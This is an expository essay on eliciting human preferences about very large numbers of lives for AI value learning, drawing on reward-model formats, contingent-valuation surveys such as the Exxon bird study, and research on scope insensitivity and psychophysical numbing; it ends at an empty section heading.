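# Eliciting human preferences over astronomically large outcomes for value learning

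## What raters are asked and what a system learns from them

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what function to pursue from human judgements or behaviour, instead of having programmers write that function down. The judgements come from raters, who score or compare outcomes. These outcomes are usually small, such as two answers from a chatbot, but they can be very large. For example, a rater might be told that one programme saves a million people for certain, and another saves ten billion with probability p and otherwise saves nobody. The rater is then asked how high p must be for the gamble to be the better choice.

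Although few people ever need an answer, a system that helped set policy on pandemics or nuclear weapons would. Whenever it weighed a safe, modest measure against a risky one with an enormous payoff, it would be acting on some value of p, even if no rater had been asked about it. But people's stated values often barely grow with the number at stake, a pattern psychologists call scope insensitivity. A system trained on such values could learn the same pattern, or extend it to quantities no rater considered.

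Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, outlined a system that learns values from labelled examples. It builds a model of the world, predicts the outcomes its actions could bring about, rates them, and takes the action with the best-rated outcome. People's labelled examples adjust the ratings. Soares worried about what the examples leave out. If the training set contains happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, but no puppets, the simplest rule that fits may also give high ratings to puppets that mimic happiness. He wanted a system to identify the dimensions on which it has little data and ask its operators about them. Quantity is plausibly one of these, since judgements about ten or a thousand lives don't settle how to rate outcomes involving ten billion. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the general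 difficulty the value generalization problem. People care about far more than their actions can demonstrate, so a system must predict the rest from a limited sample.

The term "value learning" is still used, though its meaning has shifted slightly. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to mean learning how well decisions accord with values from human interactions or examples, and notes that few implementations exist. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to any specific human value. So if ten billion lives get a low score, we can't tell from the score whether the raters misjudged the number or meant what they answered.

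### Four ways of asking

Preference elicitation means getting people to reveal how much they value one outcome relative to another. The usual formats are rating, choosing, pricing and matching, and very large numbers cause different problems in each.

In rating, a person gives an outcome a score. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), annotators scored chatbot answers from 1 to 7, each answer on its own. Such a scale has a maximum, so a rater who gives 6 to saving a million people can give at most one point more to saving ten billion, however much better they think that is.

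In a choice task, the rater picks from a set of options. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a paper on recommendation software, gives the simplest form of the question, "Which item from set I do you prefer?" *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses a version in which both options describe the state of the world, and the only permitted answers are "A" and "B". The experimenters also swap the order of the options and count how often each one is chosen, which turns a binary answer into a probability. For the opening question, a single choice shows only whether the rater's threshold lies above or below the p offered.

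In pricing, raters state how much money an outcome is worth to them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected over 25,000 such judgements from five labellers, who stated how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing between the answers. A price scale has no maximum, but a rater's budget is finite, so the price a rater puts on ten billion lives partly measures that budget.

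In matching, the rater supplies the number that makes two options equally good. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012) gives an example in which a person is offered a 10% chance of $2,500 and must state what chance of $750 would be equally attractive. Someone who goes by average winnings answers one in three. The opening question is also a matching question, in which the rater supplies p. When the missing number is a quantity, the answer is called an equivalence number, and the ratio of the two matched quantities is an exchange rate.

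Experimenters can also get a matching answer from a list of choices. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes the multiple price list, in which each row offers a safer and a riskier bet, and the riskier bet improves with each row. The row at which a person switches to the riskier bet shows how much extra expected value they demand for taking the risk. In the paper's example, the chance of the better prize rises by ten percentage points per row. These steps are too coarse for the ten-billion gamble, because raters with thresholds of one in ten thousand and one in twenty would switch at the same row.

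Experiments have found that people can rank the same options differently depending on the response format, although the standard theory of choice assumes that the formats agree. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* compares this assumption to weighing two objects, where every sound method should find the same one heavier. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that attractiveness ratings and buying prices put the same gambles in different orders. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) attributed such reversals to the fact that people give payoffs more weight when the answer is also a sum of money.

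Bansal and colleagues found that human ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of pairs of chatbot answers. That figure overstates the conflict between the two formats, because it includes pairs in which the answers got equal scores but one won the direct comparison, and because annotators agreed with one another's choices only 62.7% of the time. Annotators also saw the inconsistent pairs as closer in quality. The formats might therefore agree better on outcomes as far apart as a million lives and ten billion, but they might not if raters register both numbers simply as "huge".

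A related difference is whether the rater judges one outcome alone (separate evaluation) or several side by side (joint evaluation). Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that the value people attach to an attribute can vary systematically between the two.

### From answers to scores

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score outcomes or answers, and its scores then guide another system. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a general approach to alignment in which a reward model is trained on the user's feedback and an agent is then trained to score highly on it.

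Each format needs its own fitting method. Bansal and colleagues rescaled the 1-to-7 ratings to 0 to 1 and fitted a model to them by minimizing squared error. For choices, they discarded ties and used the Bradley-Terry model to fit scores that tend to be higher for the preferred answer. In that model, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. Whitfill and Slocum fitted the difference between two scores directly to the stated price. The simplest way to use the scores is to generate several answers and keep the one that scores highest.

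All of these recipes treat an answer as a more or less noisy measurement of a value the rater already has. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people depart from optimal choice systematically, so modelling those departures as random noise gets their values wrong. They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values instead of retrieving them from a stored list. This second claim seems very likely to be right when the question is about ten billion lives, since hardly anyone has a stored valuation to report.

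### Four shapes of value

Suppose a system has recovered how a rater values saving n lives. Most of the value functions people have proposed are linear, power, logarithmic or bounded. Linear value counts every life the same, so n lives are worth n. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic 2023), an essay on genocide that dates from 2007, says this follows naturally from valuing every human life equally. Power value is n^a, with a below 1. Logarithmic value adds the same amount for every tenfold increase in lives. Bounded value approaches a ceiling as n grows. The table uses a = 0.2 for the power function and n/(n + 1,000,000) for the bounded function, which reaches half its ceiling at a million lives.

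| Shape | 10 lives | 1,000,000 lives | 10,000,000,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, n | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| Power, n^0.2 | 1.6 | 15.8 | 100 |
| Logarithmic, log10 n | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Bounded, n/(n + 1,000,000) | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |

The rows use different units, so only the ratios within a row are meaningful. Every row except the linear one shows compression, in which value grows more slowly than quantity. The term applies whether or not this is a mistake. Value could also grow faster than quantity. Slovic notes an argument that large losses of life are disproportionately serious because they threaten the survival of a whole community.

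Scope elasticity puts the degree of compression into one number. It is the percentage change in stated value for a one per cent change in quantity, and between two quantities n1 and n2 with values v1 and v2 it is

E = ln(v2/v1) / ln(n2/n1).

An elasticity of 1 means that value rises in proportion to the number of lives, and 0 means that it doesn't respond. *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an elasticity of 0.4, where 10% more environmental quality raises willingness to pay by 4%. The power function in the table has an elasticity of 0.2 everywhere. The logarithm's elasticity falls as the numbers rise, from 0.16 between ten lives and a million to 0.06 between a million and ten billion. The bounded function's elasticity falls from 0.94 to 0.08 over the same two ranges, so a rater who valued lives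 this way would look almost linear in any study that stopped well short of a million.

Elasticities from different studies may not be directly comparable, because they can depend on the formula used. Dugstad and colleagues use a midpoint formula, which divides each change by the average of its two end values. For a value that grows as n^0.2, this formula gives nearly the exponent, 0.2, over small ranges, but about 0.73 when n goes from a million to ten billion.

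### What the shape decides

Any increasing function ranks ten billion lives above a million, so the function's shape doesn't matter if every comparison is between more and less of the same good. A system that only ever had to choose the larger number would behave identically under every row of the table, and a million such comparisons would teach it nothing about the shape. Whitfill and Slocum make a parallel point about chatbots. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a glaring spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The choices look equally lopsided, though the improvement in medical advice matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such better-or-worse comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

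The shape of the value function determines the choice when quantity is traded against something else, as it is against probability in the opening question. Suppose saving nobody has a value of zero and the rater weights value by probability. The gamble then equals the sure million when p times the value of ten billion lives equals the value of a million, so p is the ratio of the last two columns in the table: 0.0001 under linear value, about 0.16 under n^0.2, and 0.6 under log10 n. (Strictly, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but using log10(n + 1) avoids this and still gives 0.6.) A system with linear values would therefore take the gamble at a probability of one in a thousand, while one with logarithmic values would refuse it even at one in two, choosing a certain million lives over an expected five billion.

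If value is bounded, p depends on how many lives it takes to reach half the maximum value. When that half-way point is a million lives, p is 0.5. It rises to 0.999 if the half-way point is a thousand lives, and falls to 0.0011, not far from the linear answer, if it is a billion. We can therefore predict very little about how a system would choose from knowing only that it treats value as bounded.

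The shape of the value function also affects other trades. Suppose a rater judges saving a thousand lives equal to preserving one particular forest, and values each further forest of that kind equally. Ten billion lives are then worth ten million forests under linear value, about 25 under n^0.2, and 3.3 under the logarithm. The shape also matters when raters are pooled. Averaging one linear and one logarithmic rater, each rescaled so that ten billion lives score 1, gives a threshold of 0.30 for the gamble, which neither rater would accept as their own.

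Small-scale data cannot settle the matter either. A power function with an exponent of about 0.24 can equal log10 n at both ten lives and a thousand. At a hundred lives, the power function gives 1.7 and the logarithm gives 2.0, a gap that ordinary noise between raters could hide. At ten billion lives, they give 140 and 10, and their thresholds for the gamble are 0.11 and 0.6, respectively.

### Where compression comes from

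At least three kinds of rater could answer 0.6, not counting those who simply dislike gambling with lives.

A rater may value larger outcomes less than proportionally because they have misunderstood the number. "Million" and "billion" are similar words, and a person may know that ten billion is more than a million without grasping that it is ten thousand times more. *When Is More Better?* says people can be insensitive to magnitude when they have nothing to compare a given level with and so can't tell how good it is. *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive* proposes a more specific mechanism, based on consumer research. Quick, intuitive judgement favours ranking amounts (256 gigabytes is more than 128, which is more than 64), while noticing that one gap is twice the other takes slower calculation. In its seven studies, intuitive judgement could produce diminishing or increasing marginal value,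 depending on which options were in the set. If the same holds for lives, some of the compression measured in raters' answers comes from the options offered and not from their values.

Another rater understands the ratio but feels too little in response to it. Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would risk his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about nuclear war destroying whole cities: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) reports experiments in which people who relied on feeling responded to whether something was present and largely ignored how much of it there was, so that value came close to a step function. People who relied on calculation responded more evenly to changes in amount. Szent-Györgyi plainly regarded his reaction as a failing, so a system that learned it from him would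 learn something he did not endorse.

The last rater understands the number and responds to it emotionally, but on reflection values each extra life less as the number grows. Diminishing returns are common in economics, and Dugstad and colleagues note that standard consumer theory predicts scope elasticities between 0 and 1, which well-behaved preferences can make arbitrarily small. But that result concerns what people will give up for a public good, and payers have less money left as the price rises. It does not show that the ten-billionth life matters less than the first, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible.

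A system should treat these raters differently. The first needs the number explained, the second may need arithmetic to supplement what they feel, and the third has told the system what they value. But their choices look alike, and a cleverer learning algorithm cannot be relied on to separate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, from earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann, that many combinations of values and errors fit the same behaviour, and that preferring the simplest combination does not pick out the right one. The system needs to ask further questions, such as whether the rater can say how many millions make ten billion, and whether they stand by the 0.6 once they have seen what it implies.

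## Birds, oil spills and willingness to pay

The most cited evidence of scope insensitivity comes from environmental economics, where researchers try to price things that nobody buys or sells. Their main tool is contingent valuation, a survey that describes a public good, such as cleaner water, and asks what the respondent would pay for it. Part of the answer is nonuse value, which is what a species or coastline is worth to people who will never see it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, ignoring nonuse value could significantly understate the total loss from environmental damage. Nonuse value is also hard to measure. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, point out that respondents have no market experience of such goods and have probably never thought about pricing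 them. Raters asked about ten billion lives also have no market experience to draw on and have probably never thought about pricing those lives.

### The bird survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected a damage claim based on contingent valuation, so it hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to investigate the method. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports their experiments. In the best known, three separate groups stated what they would pay for a programme to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds, respectively, from dying in ponds of waste oil. The groups gave essentially the same answer. Desvousges recalls in a preface to the 2010 reprint that this surprised him, because he had expected the survey to pass such a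 simple test.

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, a defence of the method, Carson (1997) reports mean willingness to pay of $80, $78 and $88, with a median of $25 in all three groups. Between 2,000 and 200,000 birds, the scope elasticity is ln(88/80)/ln(100), or about 0.02. At that rate, a programme would have to save about 350 trillion times as many birds to double the mean payment.

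The survey had weaknesses. Carson notes that respondents filled in the forms themselves in Atlanta shopping malls, and that many were young. The forms also described the programmes as saving "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so a respondent who relied on the percentages may have seen a gap much smaller than a hundredfold. A few very high answers also distorted the means. After trimming the extremes, Carson found that willingness to pay rose significantly with the share of birds saved, by about $8.50 per percentage point from a base of $47. But the elasticity was still only about 0.07, and Carson concedes that the survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

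In another Exxon-sponsored experiment, Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. Their mean willingness to pay was $84, $62 and $122 for the three numbers of birds, from smallest to largest. When Carson dropped the two largest answers, the means became $54, $62 and $88, which rise with the number of birds at an elasticity of about 0.11. That is five times the elasticity in the original study, but still close to zero.

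However, it was unreasonable to expect an elasticity of 1 here. Someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 for 200,000, and few households would do that however much they cared about birds. We therefore can't infer from the survey whether people value birds linearly. It is still surprising that the mean rose by only $8, since most respondents could presumably have afforded a larger increase.

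### Drinking water

Willingness to pay can also rise much more slowly than the number of human lives at stake. *Scope Insensitivity*, a widely linked essay, cites a 1995 article by Carson and Mitchell for a study of chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 annual deaths per 1,000 people, willingness to pay rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, which is an elasticity of about 0.22.

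These figures are second-hand, and the unit looks doubtful. At 2.43 deaths per 1,000, tap water would kill about 24 people a year in a town of 10,000. An error in the unit alone would not affect the elasticity, which depends only on ratios, but an error in either endpoint would change it. Carson lists his 1986 drinking-water study with Mitchell, which may have used the same data, among the surveys in which people did respond to quantity. Both descriptions can be right, because willingness to pay did rise, but only fourfold for a 600-fold increase in risk.

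Another of the essay's examples is less well supported. The essay repeats a finding, first presented by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that Toronto residents would pay little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one small region. But Carson read a difference of about 50% from Kahneman's graph, and Kahneman had published no statistical test of that difference.

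### Why the payments barely move

One explanation, which *Scope Insensitivity* takes from Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, is that people value a typical image. On this account, a respondent pictures one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and the feeling it evokes sets most of the payment. The image is the same for 2,000 birds and 200,000, so the payment may rise a little with the number of birds, but not in proportion to it.

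Kahneman and Knetsch proposed instead that respondents are buying moral satisfaction, often called a warm glow. The amount they pay to feel that they have done their part depends on their finances and character but not on the number of birds. Carson replies that motives matter little to an economist, because if a person really would pay $80, the programme is worth $80 to them. That seems right if the aim is to predict payments, but it is a poor answer if a system is to learn how much birds matter, because the warm glow benefits the payer.

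Respondents may also doubt that the larger programme would work. Suppose a person would pay $50 for a small programme they trust to work, and $200 for a large one if it were certain to work, but they give the large one only a 25% chance of success. If they scale the payment by that chance, they offer $50 for each. Carson reports that respondents in Kentucky valued a plan to preserve 100% of the state's horse farms less than a plan to preserve 75%, probably because they found the full plan implausible.

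Finally, the extra quantity may really be worth less. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, respondents highly valued two successive rises in the water level but valued a further rise much less. According to Carson, that last rise would have toppled many of the lake's famous tufa towers. The respondents were right to value it less, and a researcher who looked only at the volume of water would have mistaken their answers for inattention.

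### The NOAA panel and the scope test

The bird survey mattered because of the dispute over the spill. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel, chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to judge whether surveys could measure nonuse values reliably. The panel's 1993 report mentioned the bird survey and, according to Desvousges, required any such survey to pass a scope test. In a scope test, researchers ask independent samples about different quantities and check whether the answers change with the quantity.

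Researchers usually checked whether the difference was statistically significant, and the result can depend on the test. An Exxon-sponsored study by Diamond and colleagues priced three wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. They used a test that ignored the order of the sizes and found no significant difference (p = 0.42). Carson reports that he and Flores then fitted a line to payment against acreage in the same data and found a clear effect (p = 0.01).

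Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, stress that the panel did not want a purely statistical test of sensitivity. In a 1994 addendum, its members complained that such a test depends "(foolishly) on the sample size", since a large enough survey will find any difference significant. They would reject surveys whose estimates were "implausibly unresponsive" to the size of the damage. Economists still disagree about what elasticity would meet that standard.

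### The adding-up test

The adding-up test is stricter because it checks the size of the response as well as its direction. One group prices a large programme and another prices a small part of it. A third group is told that the small part is already going ahead, and prices the rest. The prices for the two parts should add up to the price for the whole programme.

Suppose people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. A group that knows the first 2,000 birds are safe should then pay about $8 to save the other 198,000. (Strictly, this group should also have paid $80 already, so that everyone has the same money left.) If they do offer $8, the small gap between $80 and $88 may reflect a real but extreme preference, in which people care a lot that some birds survive and hardly at all how many. If they offer $85, no value function of any shape fits the answers, because people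 would pay $165 to save the birds in two steps but only $88 to save them all at once.

This makes the test useful for value learning, although it cannot show which shape of value function is correct. Linear, power, logarithmic and bounded functions all pass it, because in each case the value of the rest is the value of the whole minus the value of the first part.

Carson objects that the versions of the test proposed by critics rely on strong extra assumptions. He cites work showing that Diamond's version, applied to the bird survey, treats keeping birds from dying in oil as equivalent to adding the same number of birds to the population. A respondent who particularly minds birds drowning in oil would violate that assumption without being confused. The test is also complex and expensive to run, so few researchers use it. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to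 scope in contingent valuation*, examined studies that had run scope tests and found that only three made it possible to assess whether the response was large enough.

### How many surveys pass

Carson argues that insensitivity results from bad surveys. His review lists 31 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different answers to different quantities, 19 of them about goods with substantial nonuse value. One concerned different numbers of deaths in car accidents. He says the failures tend to come from small samples, poor design, telephone or shopping-mall interviews, and larger programmes that respondents found less believable. He also cites 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from behaviour, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. However, behaviour reveals little about goods like the birds, which people value without using.

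The list refutes the claim that respondents always ignore quantity. It is weaker evidence about how often they do, because Carson was looking for counterexamples to that claim, and six of the 31 studies are his own. He also used a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, and a study could qualify even if willingness to pay rose only slightly with quantity.

Burrows and colleagues found that 54% of 111 studies of goods with wholly or partly nonuse value failed the scope test. The failure rate rose from 49% up to 2001 to 59% afterwards. If poor technique were the main cause, the rate should have fallen as researchers learned from early mistakes. Only 21 studies allowed an estimate of elasticity. Twelve of these estimates were below 0.2, including nine below 0.1, and only three exceeded 0.5.

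Burrows and colleagues take this as a sign that warm glow is an important part of what such surveys measure. It may well be, but low elasticities alone don't establish this, because disbelief and diminishing value would produce them too. Jerry Hausman, who edited a volume of Exxon-sponsored research, went further and concluded, according to the OECD's account of the debate, that respondents "invent their answers on the fly". A later defence, *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach*, argues that many results once seen as violations of economic theory are consistent with it, and that others also appear in people's actual behaviour.

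### Four sizes of oil spill

Lopes and Kipperberg used a single survey to investigate which explanations mattered. In 2013, 1,400 Norwegians read that a ship accident would cause an oil spill in the Lofoten archipelago within ten years unless the country took new preventive measures. Each person saw one of four spills, ranging from 5 to 400 kilometres of soiled coast, and said yes or no to a yearly tax to prevent it. The estimated payments rose with the size of the spill, from 1,086 kroner to 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869, but only the payments for the smallest and largest spills differed significantly.

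Allowing for disbelief brought the biggest improvement. Although the survey presented the spill as certain, respondents on average gave the small spill a 54% chance of happening and the very large one 27%. Once the model held these beliefs equal across the spills, the estimates ran from 1,020 to 2,394 kroner, and the p-value for the test across all four sizes fell from 0.14 to 0.09. Assuming in advance that each extra kilometre matters less than the one before lowered it to 0.07 without changing the elasticity. Excluding the quarter of respondents who gave only invalid reasons for their votes had also helped. Allowing for warm glow raised the elasticity but did not improve the significance tests. Income, past visits to Lofoten and experience of oil spills made no clear difference to sensitivity.

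The p-values deserve little weight, because Lopes and Kipperberg tried many adjustments after the fact and the original result was already near the threshold. The change in the estimates is more interesting, because respondents' beliefs about how likely a spill was had hidden part of their response to its size. A system that treated the payments purely as a measure of value would have got that value wrong.

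Lopes and Kipperberg report an elasticity of 0.27 between the smallest and largest spills, or 0.41 after correcting for beliefs, and judge 0.2 adequate. They use the midpoint formula, which gives much higher figures than the logarithmic one over ranges this wide. The table compares the two. Its last column shows the lowest chance of saving ten billion lives that a rater would accept over saving one million for certain, if the logarithmic elasticity applied to lives and held at every scale.

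| Survey | Rise in quantity | Rise in payment | Elasticity, logarithmic | Elasticity, midpoint | Chance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100-fold | 1.1-fold | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Drinking water | 600-fold | 4.0-fold | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Lofoten, as answered | 80-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Lofoten, beliefs held equal | 80-fold | 2.3-fold | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Under the logarithmic formula, even the corrected Lofoten figure falls just short of 0.2. The last column is an extrapolation, not a finding about lives, but it shows how much can depend on a survey's details. Correcting for beliefs about oil spills, for example, roughly halves the chance required.

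### What a scope test can show about a rater

Researchers can't directly observe what 200,000 birds are worth to a respondent. In his foreword to the reprint of Desvousges and colleagues, Kevin Boyle notes that they have to infer accuracy from parallel experiments, such as comparing hypothetical payments with cash. A review of 28 studies of this kind found that people typically overstated what they would pay, by a median of 35%. But paying cash shows only that people are willing to pay the amount they stated. Someone who pays $80 regardless of the number of birds might still agree, on reflection, that the number should have affected the amount.

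If a large, well-run survey fails a scope test, the quantity has left little trace in the answers, and a reward model trained on them will have little from which to learn how much numbers matter. If it passes, respondents noticed the quantity and wanted more of the good, as they would under any increasing value function. Neither result convicts an individual rater of an error. Each person in the bird survey saw one number, so nobody claimed that 2,000 birds were worth the same as 200,000, and they might have answered differently with both programmes side by side. (A language model can take every version of the question separately, so researchers can run the test on a single model.)

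Adding-up questions can also help explain one person's answers. The rater who would accept the ten-billion gamble only at a probability of 0.6 or higher answers as someone with logarithmic values would. If the rater does have such values, and a million of the ten billion people are already safe, the rater should value saving the other 9,999 million only two-thirds as much as saving the first million. A rater who rejects that does not have logarithmic values over lives and must have chosen 0.6 for another reason, such as a dislike of gambling with lives.

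## How people judge millions, billions and mass deaths

A rater who wants a 60% chance of saving ten billion lives before giving up the certainty of saving a million may be misjudging how large ten billion is, or may know exactly how large it is and feel little difference. Psychologists have mostly studied these two failures separately. Some ask people to mark large numbers on a line, a task that involves little feeling. Others describe disasters with numbers small enough for anyone to understand, and find that people's concern still depends only weakly on the number of lives.

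### Where people put a million

On a number line from a thousand to a billion, a million belongs about 0.1% of the way along. In 2013, Landy, Silbert and Goldin asked American adults to place numbers between a million and a trillion on lines of this kind. About half placed the numbers roughly linearly. Nearly all the others put a million about halfway between a thousand and a billion. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* gives the share who did this as about 35% and notes that the samples in the two experiments weren't huge.

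The middle of that line stands for about 500 million, so these people overstated a million about 500-fold relative to a billion. A logarithmic scale would also put a million in the middle, but they were not using one, since they spaced numbers evenly within each half of the line. They seemed to treat "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" as equal steps in a count. The table shows where three kinds of placement would put the same numbers on the line.

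| Number | Linear | Segmented | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 25% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 50.5% | 67% |
| 500,000,000 | 50% | 75% | 95% |

The participants also evaluated imaginary geopolitical scenarios, and those with the segmented pattern tended to be more optimistic than linear placers about political strategies that would achieve very little. The placements in the table may explain this. A government that finds $10 million towards a $1 billion debt has covered 1% of it, but on the segmented line 10 million is already past halfway. A rater with the same habit might think that a programme saving 10 million people out of a billion had achieved half its goal. This is only a correlation, and poor numeracy or carelessness could have produced both the bad placements and the optimism. Still, it suggests that the error also affects judgements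 outside the number-line task.

It could also affect the ten-billion gamble. Suppose a rater values every life equally but treats zero, a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion as evenly spaced. Ten billion then seems barely larger than a billion, and the rater will want a 66% chance of saving ten billion people before giving up the certainty of saving a million. Someone who really values lives logarithmically would want 60%, so the two raters are easy to confuse.

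Two more questions would separate them. If the choice is between a certain 100 million lives and a chance of saving a billion, the rater who misreads the numbers will want 70%. If it is between a certain billion and a chance of ten billion, they will want 99.7%. The logarithmic rater will want about 90% both times. (These figures assume that people's choices about lives follow their marks on a line, which may not be true.)

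Someone who misplaces numbers on a number line doesn't necessarily have a distorted sense of quantity. In *Knowledge on the line*, Chesney and Matthews (2013) got adults to produce logarithmic-looking placements, over ranges they can usually handle linearly, by manipulating how familiar the number symbols were. Raters might therefore answer differently depending on whether they read "ten billion", "10,000,000,000" or "10^10".

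Number words also influence people who place numbers accurately. The later study *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation* found jumps in position and response time near the boundaries between thousands, millions and billions in most or all participants, although the 2013 experiments had suggested that only a minority relied on the words this way. Inaccurate participants shifted numbers towards the centre of their category, while accurate ones exaggerated the differences within it. So even a numerate rater may treat the gap between 900 million and 1.1 billion differently from the equal gap between 1.1 and 1.3 billion.

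### Training people on nested scales

*Dealing with Big Numbers* (Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley, 2016) explains these errors with a model in which people store a magnitude partly as a value and partly as a category. When they don't know the value, they guess near the middle of the category. Small, familiar numbers fall into many categories, but very large ones may share just two, such as "big" and "really big". Students in the paper's experiment often put both the appearance and disappearance of the dinosaurs near the middle of a line covering the Earth's history. The correct positions are about 5% and 1.4% of the way back from the present.

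The experiment tested whether giving people more categories would help. Some of the 80 students spent 45 minutes working through ten time lines, each a metre long. The first covered 20 years of their own lives and the last the 4.6 billion years since the Earth formed. On each new line, they calculated where the earlier lines would fit. Human evolution, at six million years, filled a metre on its own line and just over a millimetre on the last. The other students spent the same amount of time matching the ten periods to their lengths and putting them in order on slips of paper. Everyone then had a second session, of one type or the other, on distances from 11 miles to 4.8 billion miles.

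Students who used nested lines in both sessions later placed events, objects and numbers more accurately than students who had only put things in order. Judging by the test statistics, each gain was about one standard deviation, which is large for 90 minutes of training. Even one nested session helped students place numbers on a line that ended at 4.6 billion, but the type of training made no detectable difference on a line that ended at 542 million.

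The training did not make people precise, however. Across all four groups, the average error on the longer scale was about 25 millimetres on a 173.5-millimetre line, or some 670 million. The students took the test straight after training, so we don't know how long the gain would last, and nobody asked them to value anything. The experimenter rated 11 of the 60 students who did calculations as poor at them, meaning they struggled with problems such as 400 divided by 100. Raters who struggle with such problems probably won't work out for themselves that ten billion is ten thousand times a million.

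A version for raters could show a village within a city, the city within a country and the country within the world. But it would run out of familiar populations at about eight billion people, before it reached the larger number in the gamble.

### Psychophysical numbing

In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is large enough relative to what is already there. A candle brightens a dark room but makes no visible difference in sunlight. S. S. Stevens later found that a power function, usually with an exponent below 1, describes many sensations. If the exponent for brightness is 0.5, a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) proposed that people respond to deaths in a similar way and called this psychophysical numbing.

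Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite experiments by Summers and colleagues in which people judged the death tolls of wars. The judgements fitted a power function with an exponent of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about twice as great. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say about three times, but that would need an exponent of 0.5.) When the experimenters presented the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, almost linear. If these exponents applied to saving lives at every scale, the threshold for the ten-billion gamble would be about 1 in 19 with the first and about 1 in 9,000 with the second. Since the deaths were the same in both versions, a system that learned either exponent would partly be learning an effect of the question's wording.

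Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues based their experiments on the crisis of 1994, when over a million people fled from Rwanda to Zaire. In one experiment, 54 students imagined being an official in a small developing country and choosing between government programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera by providing clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a domestic transport or employment programme, but not with each other, on a scale from −6 (strong preference against the refugee programme) to 6 (strong preference for it). The average rating was 0.45 for the programme in the small camp and −0.20 for the one in the large camp.

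Most students knew that both programmes would save the same number of people, so misreading the number can't explain the difference. When the researchers asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference, and 14% favoured the larger camp. The 22 students who called the two equally good had still tended to favour the smaller camp in the earlier comparisons, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

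In another experiment, 162 students considered sending a plane with equipment to purify enough water to keep 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly believed the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.

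The students also responded weakly to probability. They rated a plane that was certain to work 5.67 and one with a 60% chance of working 5.33, although the second would save 40% fewer people on average. Raters who respond this weakly to probability may give an unreliable p in the ten-billion gamble, however they value the numbers of lives.

### Proportions of lives

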